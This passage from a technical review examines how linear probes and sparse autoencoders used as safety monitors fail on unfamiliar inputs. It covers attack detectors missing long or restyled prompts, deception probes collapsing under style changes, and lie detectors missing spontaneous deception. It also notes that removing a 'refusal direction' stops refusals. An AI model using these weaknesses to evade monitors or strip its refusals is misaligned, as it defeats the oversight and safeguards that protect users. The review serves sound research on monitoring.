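The AlphaEvolve probe came from an automated search in which a language model repeatedly rewrote the probe's code and kept the versions with the lowest error. It also takes maxima over tokens and performed about as well as the rolling probe overall. The search used some long prompts to evaluate candidates, so the probe's result on long prompts does not only reflect generalisation from short ones.

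Adding long prompts to the attention probe's training set also reduced missed long attacks, from 88% to 1.34%, but made training 22 times as expensive because the activations of million-token prompts don't fit in the accelerators' memory. The new pooling methods achieve much of the same improvement while training only on short prompts, which avoids the extra expense. On 12 public classification datasets with matching training and test data, the plain attention probe did about as well as any other, including those with the new pooling methods.

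Pooling cannot fix every shift, because it changes only how token scores are combined, not what they depend on. The rolling probe missed 26% of multi-turn attacks, compared with 36% for the attention probe and 14% for Gemini 2.5 Flash with a detection prompt. It also flagged 11% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, while the attention probe flagged 3%. The rolling probe may therefore miss fewer attacks than the attention probe partly because it is more likely to flag any conversation of this kind. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation needs diverse training data as well as a suitable architecture.

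The paper's summary measure averages the errors on all test sets, using the same weights as the threshold rule, and this average can hide a failure. The attention probe misses nearly nine in ten long attacks, but its score of 3.53% seems only modestly worse than the rolling probe's 2.64%.

Another safeguard is to pass uncertain cases to a language model. A system that used the probe's result when its score was extreme and sent the remaining prompts, about 8%, to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than either alone, although the margins of error were wide. This corrects the probe's mistakes only when its score is near the threshold. As the worked example in the previous section showed, a probe can give extreme but wrong scores on unusual inputs, and those inputs would never reach the language model. Inputs built to mislead a probe are harder still, and none of the classifiers tested handled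 them reliably.

### Changes of style and format

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested whether deception probes still work when the writing style changes. It used Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once with a system prompt to be honest and once with a system prompt to give false answers. Logistic probes on the last token of the response reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 on held-out answers. Kumar then had the models answer in eight styles, including pirate talk, academic prose and sarcasm, with 200 honest and 200 deceptive responses per style.

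The mean AUROC over the eight styles was 0.652 for the 1B model, 0.759 for 4B, 0.609 for 12B and 0.485 for 27B. Kumar attributes the decline above 4B to larger models following style instructions more faithfully, which would remove the cues the probe had learned from plain answers. Four sizes from one family are too few to establish a trend with scale.

Kumar then added four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four. The mean AUROC on these unseen styles was 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B model. He concludes that the failures came from narrow training data.

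The added styles improved the 27B model's results less than it appears, because the first experiment read activations at layer 27 and the second at layer 34. A probe trained only on plain answers had an AUROC of 0.485 on the four unseen styles at layer 27 and 0.921 at layer 34. Adding styles to the training data raised AUROC at layer 34 by another 0.062, so most of the recovery came with the change of layer. The added styles may also have helped indirectly, since augmented training led to the choice of layer 34. Sarcasm improved most, from 0.793 to 0.932, while childlike answers were already at 1.000 without the added styles.

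There is also some doubt about what the probe detects. In 29–41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model gave the correct answer despite the instruction to lie. The probe for the 27B model separated these from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.998, about as well as it separated actual lies. It may have learned to detect an intention to deceive, or just the presence of one kind of system prompt, and its success on unseen styles is compatible with both.

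A probe can depend even more heavily on a prompt's format. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examines probes meant to show whether a model's internal activity distinguishes evaluations from real use. At every layer tested, probes trained on standard data classified more than 94% of real-use prompts as evaluations when the prompts were laid out like a benchmark. Probes trained on paired data, in which each context appears in both formats, classified prompts by context instead. Both kinds of probe still classified every prompt from two safety benchmarks as real use. Pairing the data thus corrected the reliance on format but did not make the probes general detectors of evaluations.

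Some probes withstand controlled changes to their inputs. *Legible Failures* (2026) describes a probe that detects when a model mixes up which facts belong to which entity in its prompt. The researchers trained the probe once, then changed the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interfering material. Averaged over these three changes, the probe detected errors better than the model's own confidence did, by 0.100, and it did better on all six models. When they combined two changes, it still did better on five.

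### New sources of harmful prompts

Changing the dataset changes several properties of the inputs at once. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, with 4 to 72 billion parameters, to detect malicious prompts. Each training set combined harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset with one malicious dataset, either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on held-out examples, but between 0% and 43.4% accurate on two other malicious datasets, HarmBench and AdvBench.

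HarmBench and AdvBench contain only malicious prompts here, so accuracy on them is the share of attacks caught at the original threshold. Threshold drift alone could make that share low, even if the probe still ranks malicious prompts above harmless ones. Results on Dolly, a new harmless dataset, make that explanation unlikely for one of the training sets. With ForbiddenQuestions as the malicious training data, the probes for six of the seven models flagged a smaller share of HarmBench's attacks (0–7.5%) than of Dolly's harmless prompts (4.8–11%), so at that threshold they did worse than flagging prompts at random.

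Several further tests suggest that the probes relied on surface patterns:

- Probes on the first layer, where the network has done little processing, still reached 94–98% accuracy on held-out data. A simple classifier based on word counts did nearly as well as the probes, with most scores above 95%. The original datasets are therefore easy to separate by vocabulary and phrasing, although this alone doesn't prove that probes on later layers use the same cues.
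- GPT-4o rewrote the malicious prompts with harmless content and the same grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes classified only 8–37% of these correctly as harmless.
- On harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process, the false alarm rate was 40–80%.

The team also paraphrased the harmless rewrites. Accuracy recovered to 83–100%, which they take as evidence that the probes depend on instructional phrasing. This step is weaker than the others because the probes classify most unfamiliar prompts as harmless, including real attacks from HarmBench. They may have classified the paraphrased prompts correctly only because those prompts were unfamiliar. Paraphrasing the original malicious prompts as well would help separate the two explanations.

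When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models classified 96.5–100% of each dataset correctly. They could therefore distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones when asked, but this does not guarantee that the distinction was available along one direction in the activations that the probes read.

Each of these probes was trained on only one malicious dataset. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports a broader test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in which probes trained on 28 datasets were tested on a 29th. The best design, an attention probe, reached a mean AUROC of 0.918, versus 0.998 on held-out examples from the training datasets. The standard deviation of accuracy across held-out datasets was 0.25–0.30, compared with about 0.01 in ordinary cross-validation, and the choice of held-out dataset affected performance more than the choice of probe did.

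The contrast with Wang and colleagues' results suggests that diverse training data help, but the two studies also use different measures.

Changing the activations can also help. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction after the user's message asking the model to classify the input, and read the probe at the end of that instruction. The system discards the instruction's computations before the model generates its answer, so the answer is unaffected. They trained on 13 benchmarks, leaving one out at a time, using a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model.

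The instruction raised the mean AUC on unseen datasets by 3.8 points on Llama, 3.2 on Gemma and 0.6 on Qwen, whose scores were already high. Asking for a classification into "A" or "B", with no meaning given to either letter, worked about as well as naming the classes malicious and benign. Part of the gain may come just from reading the probe after additional text. The classification instructions did better than an instruction to read the message carefully in 38 of 52 comparisons. The researchers work at Zenity, a company that secures AI agents. They do not claim that the probe detects real harmfulness.

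### Another language

Wiryadi (2026) tested probes that McKenzie and colleagues developed to detect high-stakes interactions. He translated the evaluation data into Indonesian, a language absent from the training data, and did not retrain the probes. Mean AUROC fell from 0.905 to 0.896 on Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.897 to 0.887 on Gemma 3 12B.

These probes were already being tested under a larger shift, from synthetic training data to more natural evaluation data. Wiryadi estimates the loss from that shift at 6–13%, compared with about 1% from translation. The small effect of translation is plausible if the models represent a request's meaning similarly in both languages. The result comes from a five-week course project and one language written in the Latin alphabet, so it is weak evidence about languages that the models handle poorly.

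### Different kinds of deception

A lie-detection probe may remain accurate when the topic of the lies changes. In *Rift* (2026), a probe for the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained on lies about geography, perfectly separated lies about science and history from honest answers. Each topic had only 12 facts, and according to the paper, the probe may have learned some surface structure common to the lies on all three topics. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo and Yoo, 2025) found that probes on 1.5-billion-parameter models detected deceptive arguments no better than chance. The transfer between topics in *Rift* therefore doesn't extend to every deception task for models of this size.

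Transfer is much worse when the kind of deception changes. Kumar compared the factual lies with role-playing and with cases from MASK, a benchmark in which models under pressure contradict their own beliefs. On the 27B model, the probe trained on factual lies had an AUROC of 0.460 on role-playing and 0.147 on MASK. Probes trained on role-playing scored 0.874 on factual lies and 0.854 on MASK for the 4B model, but 0.774 and 0.222 for the 27B model.

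*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) trains probes for Gemma 2 9B on about 200 factual statements. Each statement is placed in the model's response under both an honest and a deceptive system prompt, and the probe is trained to distinguish the two prompts. It uses the average activation over the response, excluding the last five tokens so that it can't rely on whether the statement turns out to be true.

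The team first trained 2,000 probes with different prompts, facts, layers and token choices. The system prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variance in performance, and the facts for 2.5%. They then wrote prompts for 16 kinds of deception, such as concealment, bluffing and lying under pressure, and compared the resulting probes on ten deception datasets.

| Probe | Mean AUC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard honest and deceptive prompts | 0.689 | – |
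| One probe for all datasets | 0.721 | 0.032 |
| Best of the 16 types for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 | 0.108 |

The last row is an upper bound because the team picked each dataset's best probe using the same results that they report. The best of 16 probes would look better than average even if their differences were mostly noise. Splitting each dataset in half shows that the differences are partly real. The probe that did best on one half also did best on the other in 45% of trials, compared with the 6.25% expected by chance.

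A second check used synthetic conversations, each designed to show one of the 16 kinds of deception. The probe for the matching kind was among the best three in 8 of the 16 cases, compared with 3 expected by chance, and beat the standard probe in 12. Knowing the kind of deception in advance therefore helps in choosing a probe, but doesn't reliably identify the best one.

On MASK questions about facts the model had learned, even the best matched probe scored only 0.697, compared with 0.374 for the standard probe. On sandbagging, the best matched probe scored 0.657. By comparison, probes trained directly on each evaluation dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore contained enough information to classify examples in those nine datasets, though a probe trained on a dataset can also exploit its spurious correlations.

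Instructions to lie create another difference from the cases that matter most. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a lie detector separated instructed deception from truthful answers almost perfectly but barely detected deception that arose without an instruction. Only 271 of the 2,979 deceptive test responses from the 8-billion-parameter model were of the spontaneous kind. AUROC over all deceptive responses is the average over its subgroups, weighted by size. If the detector had scored exactly 1 on instructed deception and 0.5 on the rest, the total would have been

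(2,708 × 1 + 271 × 0.5) / 2,979 = 0.955.

A high overall score can therefore conceal chance performance on the rarer kind.

### Text the model did not write

Natarajan and colleagues trained their probes on statements inserted into the model's response and tested them on responses the model generated itself. This is a further shift, because a model's activations may differ between processing someone else's sentence and producing its own. This shift could have contributed to the poor transfer, but the kind of deception also changed, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

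*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* gives a more direct comparison. The researchers trained a language model further while using a lie detector on its responses. The detector read the original model's activations on text written by the newly trained version. They trained a second detector entirely on the new version's activations. For both Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, the rates of undetected deception with the two detectors agreed within the margin of error. Reading another model's text did no visible harm, but the two models were versions of the same network. Text from a human or an unrelated model could be much less familiar to the model whose activations the detector reads.

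### Narrow data or no common direction

There are two main explanations for these failures. The network may have a direction that works across cases but that narrow training data don't identify, or it may represent the cases separately, so that no such direction exists. Under either explanation, a probe trained on one case will fail on others. Training a single probe on many cases would help distinguish the two. A shared direction would let the probe succeed on all of those cases and probably on new ones, whereas separate representations would limit how well it could do even on the cases it was trained on.

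The results for harmful prompts and for format mostly favour the first explanation. Training on paired data made evaluation-awareness probes respond to context, and a probe trained on 28 datasets usually ranked prompts from a 29th well. David and Fomin's results for Gemma are more mixed. A probe tested on a source left out of training had an AUC of 0.74 without an added instruction and 0.93 with it. On Llama and Qwen, the AUCs were 0.93 and 0.96 without the instruction. How far the sources share a direction can therefore depend on the model and on the text before the point where activations are read.

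The evidence is less clear for deception. Kumar rejects a single deception direction because probes restricted to the first principal component scored only 0.61–0.80. But that component need not be related to deception, and his ordinary linear probes, which also use only one direction each, scored 0.998 or more on the same data. The restricted test therefore doesn't show that factual lies lack a single direction.

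Boxo and Yoo repeatedly found a direction that detects deception, removed it from the activations and searched again. The number of directions they found ranged from 20 in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to nearly 100 in larger models. The information is therefore redundant, but some of these directions could still detect every kind of deception. The subspace results in the previous section included a similar case for truth, with several general directions alongside narrower ones.

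Kumar's transfer failures are stronger evidence against a universal probe, but separate representations alone can't explain some of the lowest scores. If the direction learned from factual lies were unrelated to the MASK cases, its AUROC there should be about 0.5. A score of 0.147 instead suggests that the probe learned a spurious cue whose relationship to lying is reversed in the MASK cases, like the formatting in the earlier worked example. Kumar tested whether the poor transfer came from reading the wrong layer, but retraining at the target's best layer didn't improve the average. However, the averages he reports for this test don't match his transfer scores, since he gives 0.602 for the 27B model before retraining, while the six transfer scores average 0.418.

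Natarajan and colleagues' comparison is also inconclusive. Their universal probe was the best of a set of probes, each trained with one pair of system prompts. They didn't train one probe on all the kinds of deception together, so the gain of 0.032 came from selecting among narrow probes and may underestimate what diverse training could achieve. The advantage of matched probes does show that training with different prompts yields usefully different directions. Until someone trains a single probe on many kinds of deception and tests it on kinds left out of training, matching the training data to the expected threat has better support than relying on a universal detector.

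## How a sparse autoencoder encodes and rebuilds unusual activations

A probe turns an activation into one score, while a sparse autoencoder (SAE) turns it into thousands of feature strengths and a rebuilt activation. An unusual input can change which features are active, how strong they are, and how much of the activation the reconstruction misses.

### From encoder to reconstruction

Each ReLU feature is active on one side of the plane where its score, eᵢ·x + cᵢ, is zero. These planes divide activation space into regions, and all activations within a region have the same active features. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) show in *Projecting Assumptions* that each region is convex, has flat sides, and may be bounded or extend without limit.

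Within a piece, the decoder's output is

x̂ = b + Σ (eᵢ·x + cᵢ) dᵢ,

where the sum covers only the active features. This is an affine function of x, meaning a matrix times x plus a constant vector. The matrix is A = Σ dᵢeᵢᵀ, summed over the same features. Hindupur and colleagues prove that JumpReLU and TopK encoders are also affine for any given set of active features, so all of the nonlinearity lies in the choice of features. According to *SplInterp* (2025), the rank of the map on each piece equals the number of active features. With 50 active features, the reconstruction can vary along only 50 directions, even if the activation has thousands of coordinates.

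Suppose an activation moves a distance t from x along a unit vector u. As long as the active set stays the same, the error vector x − x̂ changes by t(u − Au). If Au = u, the error doesn't change, however far the activation moves. Otherwise the squared error eventually grows in proportion to t². A straight line crosses each feature's plane at most once, so the active set stops changing at some distance from the data. Beyond that distance, the ratio of the squared error to the activation's squared norm approaches ‖u − Au‖².

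Training minimises the average error on the training activations, so it barely constrains this ratio in directions where those activations hardly vary. The ratio can even exceed 1. If three active features all had u as their direction in both the encoder and the decoder, the SAE would rebuild a very large activation tu as roughly 3tu. The squared error would be about four times as large as if the SAE had output zeros.

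Unusually large activations also affect the two main selection rules, ReLU and TopK, differently. In a ReLU dictionary, a negative offset cᵢ keeps a feature inactive until eᵢ·x exceeds the offset's size. Multiplying x by a large factor makes the offset negligible, so every feature with a positive eᵢ·x becomes active. If the encoder directions were spread evenly through the space, this would be about half of the dictionary. Hindupur and colleagues define the TopK encoder without offsets for single features, so the activations that select the same k features form a pyramid that extends without limit from a central point. Moving an activation straight away from that point multiplies all the scores by the same factor, which preserves their order and keeps the same k features active.

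An activation can also be unusual because it combines familiar features in a new way. A TopK dictionary with 1,000 features and k = 10 has up to 2.6 × 10²³ active sets, although its geometry rules some of them out. The training data can cover only a tiny fraction of these sets. For any other set, the SAE applies a matrix that it never applied in training, made up of features that it learned in other combinations.

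Sharing features between pieces makes an SAE less accurate on ordinary inputs. *SplInterp* proves that the most accurate affine map for a piece comes from a principal component analysis (PCA) of the data in that piece, and that SAEs are less accurate than an autoencoder that can use a separate map for each piece. But fitting a separate map requires data from its own piece. Shared features give the SAE a reasonable chance of rebuilding a new combination of features if their directions overlap little.

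### A three-atom example

Suppose an activation has three coordinates and a dictionary has two directions, or atoms, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The encoder uses the same directions as the decoder (tied weights), and there are no offsets. In the training data, the first two coordinates lie between 0 and 2, and the third is always 0.

The input (50, 0, 0) is far outside this range, but the first feature has a strength of 50 and the reconstruction is exact. PCA also exactly reconstructs any input within the subspace it keeps. Reconstruction error therefore doesn't show that this input is unusual, although the feature's strength does.

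The input (1, 1, 3) is much closer to the training data, but it has a component in a direction that the dictionary lacks. Both features have a strength of 1, the reconstruction is (1, 1, 0), and the squared error is 9 out of a squared norm of 11. No other strengths would reduce the error, because the missing part is perpendicular to both atoms. The ordinary input (1, 1, 0) produces the same strengths, so someone who looked only at the features could not tell the two inputs apart.

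Now suppose that the training data had also contained legal text, which the network represents along (0, 0.6, 0.8), and that the dictionary had learned this direction as a third atom. The input (1, 1, 3) contains no legal text. Its third coordinate represents something new, such as medical notation. The score of the legal feature is nevertheless 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3, and the reconstruction becomes

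1 × (1, 0, 0) + 1 × (0, 1, 0) + 3 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (1, 2.8, 2.4).

The squared error falls from 9 to 1.8² + 0.6² = 3.6. By this measure the SAE handles the input better, but its strongest feature has the label "legal text", which is wrong. A larger dictionary can therefore reduce the error on an unusual input by using features that represent something else. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey of the field, points out more generally that accurate reconstruction doesn't by itself identify the directions a network uses.

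Part of the remaining error comes from the encoder. The second coordinate should be 1 but comes out as 2.8, because the second and third atoms overlap and both add to it. Strengths of 1, 0 and 3 would give (1, 1.8, 2.4), with an error of 1, the lowest possible with non-negative strengths. So 2.6 of the 3.6 comes from the strengths the encoder assigns, and the other 1 comes from the dictionary.

### More features, or different ones

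The L1 penalty applies only in training, so an unusual activation can make more features of a ReLU dictionary active. In the example, an offset of −0.6 is just enough to make the third feature inactive on the ordinary input (1, 1, 0). With that offset, the ReLU dictionary has two active features on (1, 1, 0) and three on (1, 1, 3).

A TopK dictionary with k = 2 and no offsets also uses the first two features on (1, 1, 0) and rebuilds it exactly. On (1, 1, 3), the legal feature takes one of the two places, and the first two features tie for the other. If the tie goes to the first feature, the second becomes inactive even though its score is still 1. Zhang and colleagues call this rank interference. The number of active features can't exceed two, so the shift replaces one feature with another and produces a squared error of 1.

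The error is lower here than with ReLU because dropping the second feature happens to remove the overlap. Fixing the number of active features therefore doesn't always make reconstruction worse on unusual inputs, but it does mean that the count can't be used to detect them. A ReLU dictionary doesn't always activate more features on an unusual input either. With only two atoms, it activated the same number for (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 3).

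With JumpReLU, the number of active features can rise as it does with ReLU. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes BatchTopK as fixing the average number of active features over a batch of inputs. A single unusual input can activate more features than others in its batch, but a batch made up entirely of unusual inputs can't activate more on average than an ordinary batch.

Some ordinary inputs need more features than others. Hindupur and colleagues note that concepts occupy different numbers of dimensions, and they include a synthetic test with clusters of 6 to 126 dimensions. A TopK dictionary can't give more features to the concepts that need them. High error in a TopK dictionary, or a high number of active features in a ReLU dictionary, may therefore mean only that the input is complex.

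Unlimited linear growth also results from the SAE's design. Hindupur and colleagues propose an alternative, SpaDE, which scores each feature by the distance between the activation and a learned prototype. The feature strengths are non-negative and add up to a fixed total, so the reconstruction is a weighted average of the dictionary's directions, up to a constant factor and offset. This keeps the reconstruction within a bounded region, so an input as extreme as (50, 0, 0) would produce a large error. Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE to find concepts that a flat boundary can't separate, and its effect on extreme inputs is a by-product. Because the strengths have a fixed total, at least one feature is always active, however far the activation is from every prototype.

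### Typos in a small model and a large one

*At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of whether unusual text activates more features. Large language models are trained on so much text that it is hard to find any that is certainly new to them. The team therefore trained a small version of GPT-2, with 25 million parameters and eight layers, on 650 million tokens of TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4 that should contain practically no typos. They trained the SAEs, which were ReLU dictionaries with an L1 penalty, on the same text, so typos were out of distribution for both the network and the SAEs.

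Each typo swapped two neighbouring characters, replaced a letter with one nearby on the keyboard or changed capitalisation. The model reads each character as a token, and these typos don't change the number of characters, so the clean and misspelled versions have the same number of tokens. The team used 50 stories from the validation set and 50 random sets of typos at each typo rate. The number of features active at layer 6 rose almost linearly with the share of misspelled words, and was nearly 30% higher than on the clean text when every word had a typo.

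This number counts each feature that is active anywhere in the passage once, whereas L0 counts the features active on a single token. For example, if a passage has two tokens and features 1 and 2 are active on both, it has two distinct features and an L0 of 2. If a typo makes features 1 and 3 active on the second token instead, the number of distinct features rises 50%, to three, while L0 stays at 2. Typos make repeated words differ from one another, which could by itself increase the number of distinct features in a passage. Suresh and colleagues used only L1-trained dictionaries because they wanted counts without a cap, but a TopK dictionary could also show this kind of rise, since k limits the features on each token, not the total over a passage.

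The matching test on Llama 3.1 8B used a dictionary of 65,536 features that the company Goodfire had trained on layer 19 activations from chatbot conversations. The team added typos to questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and MMLU-CF, a version built to exclude questions that models may have memorised. When 75% of the words in the MMLU-CF questions had typos, up to 10.2% more features were active, and the model's accuracy fell from 53.7% to 46.3%.

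If the toy model's growth was linear, it would have had about 22% more features at the same typo rate. A smaller effect in Llama makes sense because, as Suresh and colleagues note, its training data probably contained many typos. The chatbot conversations used to train its dictionary probably did too.

Unlike the toy experiment, the Llama test also doesn't keep the number of tokens fixed. Llama's tokens are usually longer than one character, so a typo can change how many there are. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "young", which is one token, and "youneg", which is two. If the Llama count covers whole passages, as the toy count does, the extra tokens give more features a chance to be active, which could explain part of the 10.2%.

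### Spurious features or a changed network

Suresh and colleagues interpret the extra features as largely spurious because they are "clearly not present in the normal input". However, a feature that correctly detected typos in a misspelled passage would also be absent from the clean version. The team doesn't examine what the extra features respond to, and its method deliberately avoids relying on the meaning of any single feature.

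The extra features might appear because the dictionary lacks directions for the network's response to typos, so unrelated features, like the legal feature in the example, activate instead. Alternatively, the network's activations might contain more information when the text is misspelled, and the extra features might describe it correctly.

Tsuji and colleagues found independent evidence that large networks respond to typos internally. They gave models dictionary definitions, such as "a young swan", and asked for the word. They then inserted stray characters into the most important words of the definition and looked for neurons that became more active. To rule out effects of tokenisation, they also tested correctly spelled definitions split into as many tokens as the misspelled ones. A neuron's typo score was its activity on misspelled text minus the higher of its activities on the clean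 and split versions. The Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested, including the Llama 3.1 8B model that Suresh and colleagues used, all had many high-scoring neurons in their middle layers.

Removing the 0.5% of neurons with the highest scores from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model reduced its accuracy on definitions with one typo from 86% to 73%. Removing the same number of random neurons left it at 87%. But removing the highest-scoring neurons also reduced accuracy on clean definitions, from 100% to 84%, so these neurons aren't dedicated to typos. Tsuji and colleagues suggest that they also process general features of grammar and word structure. The effects were much smaller in the 27-billion-parameter model, where accuracy on misspelled definitions fell from 95% to 91%.

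These results make it plausible that some of the extra features in Llama describe a real response to typos. They are less relevant to the toy model, which had no reason to learn about typos in training. Even so, the toy model may represent a misspelled word as several possible words at once, and features for those words could then be active without any of them being an error by the sparse autoencoder.

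A further experiment by Suresh and colleagues offers some evidence that the extra features are not the main cause of Llama's wrong answers on error-filled speech transcripts. They fine-tuned Llama to make its feature strengths on the transcripts resemble those on the clean text. The share of questions it answered exactly right rose from 49.45% to 58.33% on the transcripts and from 59.97% to 67.88% on the clean text. If the extra features had been the main cause, one would expect a much larger gain on the transcripts, but the two gains differed by only about one percentage point.

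Comparing different dictionaries on the same network would help separate the two causes. If a dictionary trained on misspelled text used fewer features on such text and left less error than the original, the original must have lacked suitable directions. Kissane and colleagues made this kind of comparison for a different shift, using the web and chat dictionaries described in the first section. On the same conversations and the same network, the web dictionary used more features and left more error than the chat dictionary, so the difference must come from the dictionaries. Some of the extra features are unrelated to the shift, since the web dictionary also used slightly more features on web text than the chat dictionary did on chat.

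Suresh and colleagues also combine reconstruction error with the activity of rare features in an "energy score" for detecting unusual inputs. Such a score can help detect them whichever cause is responsible, but the cause matters when someone reads the active features as an account of what the network is doing.

### Linear and nonlinear error

An SAE's reconstruction error can also have different sources. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) split the error vector x − x̂ into a linear and a nonlinear part. They used linear regression to find a matrix B that makes Bx as close as possible to the error vector. Bx is the linear error, and the rest is the nonlinear error. If a concept has its own direction in the network but the dictionary lacks it, that concept's contribution remains in the error, and a linear map can recover it from the activation.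 In the two-atom example, the error on any input with positive coordinates is (0, 0, x₃), which is entirely linear.

They applied this to dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, using about 247,000 activations from ordinary text. The regression explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the dictionary. A separate regression explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the squared size of the error. The error is thus far from random noise, and a linear function of an activation can estimate how badly the SAE will rebuild that activation. This function is a linear probe, so it may fail on unusual inputs for the reasons given earlier.

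When the dictionary had more features but a similar L0, the linear error shrank, while the nonlinear error stayed about the same in the middle layers and fell slightly in others. Engels and colleagues infer that the features a larger dictionary has not yet learned are in the linear part. They also trained new SAEs on each part. The fraction of variance unexplained was about 0.54 for the linear part and 0.59 for the nonlinear part, and an automated test rated the features from the linear part about 5 percentage points more interpretable. Both differences were in the expected direction but modest.

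Adding either part back to the reconstruction improved the network's next-token prediction roughly in proportion to that part's size. The nonlinear part is hard to remove by improving the encoder. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary fixed and used gradient pursuit, a search algorithm, to choose better feature strengths, much as choosing strengths of 1, 0 and 3 improved the earlier example. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

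Some nonlinear error would arise from changes in the active set even if the network's representations were linear, with one direction per concept. Within each piece of activation space where the active set stays the same, the error is exactly affine, but each piece has its own matrix, and the regression fits a single matrix to all of them. Curved representations are another possible source. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a counting task in which the network represents quantities along a curve, which a dictionary can only approximate with separate directions.

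A larger dictionary may not help most on the tokens that a small dictionary reconstructs worst. Engels and colleagues found that the tokens with large errors under small dictionaries mostly had large errors under larger ones too. They tested only ordinary text, so it is uncertain whether this pattern holds for unusual inputs.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) later applied the same decomposition to specialised text, comparing dictionaries trained on clinical text with the general-purpose Gemma Scope dictionaries for the same model, Gemma 2 9B. The clinical dictionaries left less error, and a smaller share of it was linear. The general dictionaries left more linear structure that additional features could in principle have captured. One would expect this if they lacked directions for clinical concepts that the network represents. Removing linear error automatically raises the nonlinear share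 of what remains, so the clinical dictionaries' higher nonlinear share is not a sign of failure.

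## What the dictionary's training data leaves out

The general-purpose dictionaries in the clinical comparison probably lacked some clinical directions because clinical concepts are rare in general text. An SAE has a fixed number of features and is trained to minimise average loss, so it tends to learn a feature only if that feature reduces that loss more than another would.

### The value of a rare feature

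Suppose a concept appears in a fraction p of activations, always with strength a along a unit direction that is perpendicular to everything else in the activation. Without a feature for it, the SAE leaves a squared error of a² on each of those activations. With one, the best strength under an L1 penalty λ is a − λ/2, and the average loss falls by

p(a − λ/2)²,

provided that a is greater than λ/2. Ignoring the penalty, a strong concept with a = 10 that appears once in a million tokens saves 0.0001 per token. A weak concept with a = 1 that appears once in a thousand tokens saves 0.001, so it has the better claim to a feature.

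Larger dictionaries can represent rarer concepts, but they still miss many. *Resurrecting the Salmon* notes that Templeton and colleagues' 34-million-feature dictionary had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude 3 Sonnet could list them all. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) cites the same team's estimate that a dictionary may need a billion features to reliably capture a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

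Concepts missing from the dictionary barely change the average reconstruction error if they are rare. Suppose the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is 0.70 on tokens with a missing concept and 0.20 on all others. If one token in 10,000 contains the concept, and all tokens have similar variance, the overall FVU is about 0.20005.

One remedy is to change the loss. Muhamed and colleagues replace the average with a tilted loss,

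(1/t) log((1/N) Σᵢ exp(tLᵢ)),

where Lᵢ is the loss on example i, N is the number of examples and t sets how much the largest losses count. For two examples with losses of 1 and 3, the result is close to the average of 2 when t is near zero, 2.43 when t = 1 and 2.93 when t = 10. In a test with a tiny language model and a 64-feature dictionary, a very large t reduced the maximum error and the error on rare tokens, at the cost of a slightly higher average error. No loss function can help with a concept that never appears in the training data.

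### The refusal direction

Researchers can study a gap in a dictionary more easily when they already know the direction it should contain. Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in chat models by subtracting the mean activation on harmless instructions from the mean on harmful ones. Removing this direction from the activations prevents refusals, while adding it makes a model refuse harmless requests.

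In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane and colleagues tested how well the web and chat dictionaries described in the first section rebuild the refusal direction of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. They passed activations from 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions through each dictionary and took the difference between the mean reconstructions. The decoder's offset cancels, leaving

r̂ = Σᵢ (mᵢ − nᵢ) dᵢ,

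where mᵢ and nᵢ are the mean strengths of feature i on harmful and harmless instructions. The chat dictionary's r̂ was much closer to the true refusal direction.

To measure how many features each dictionary needed, the team kept the k features with the largest differences mᵢ − nᵢ, positive or negative, and refitted their weights to match the true direction. The web dictionary needed more than 32 features to do better than the chat dictionary with one. The two dictionaries differed much less in explained variance on conversations, by about six percentage points.

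The features also differed. The chat dictionary's two largest positive contributions came from features active at the end of harmful requests. The web dictionary's two largest came from a feature often active at the end of a chatbot's response and another active on line breaks, often in text about chemistry.

In a steering test, Kissane and colleagues took the feature in each dictionary closest to the refusal direction and removed its direction from the model's activations. The feature from the chat dictionary prevented refusals more effectively than the one from the web dictionary, and slightly more effectively than the refusal direction. The web feature seemed to represent references to harm in general, since it was often active on words such as "bomb". The web dictionary may have learned only this broader concept because harmful text is fairly common on the web, while harmful instructions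 to a chatbot are rare.

The text used to train the dictionary mattered more than which model the activations came from. A dictionary trained on the base model's activations on chat text reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's own activations on web text. Even a dictionary trained only on the users' instructions, with a quarter of the tokens, reconstructed it better than the web-text dictionary did.

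### Feature drift from base to chat models

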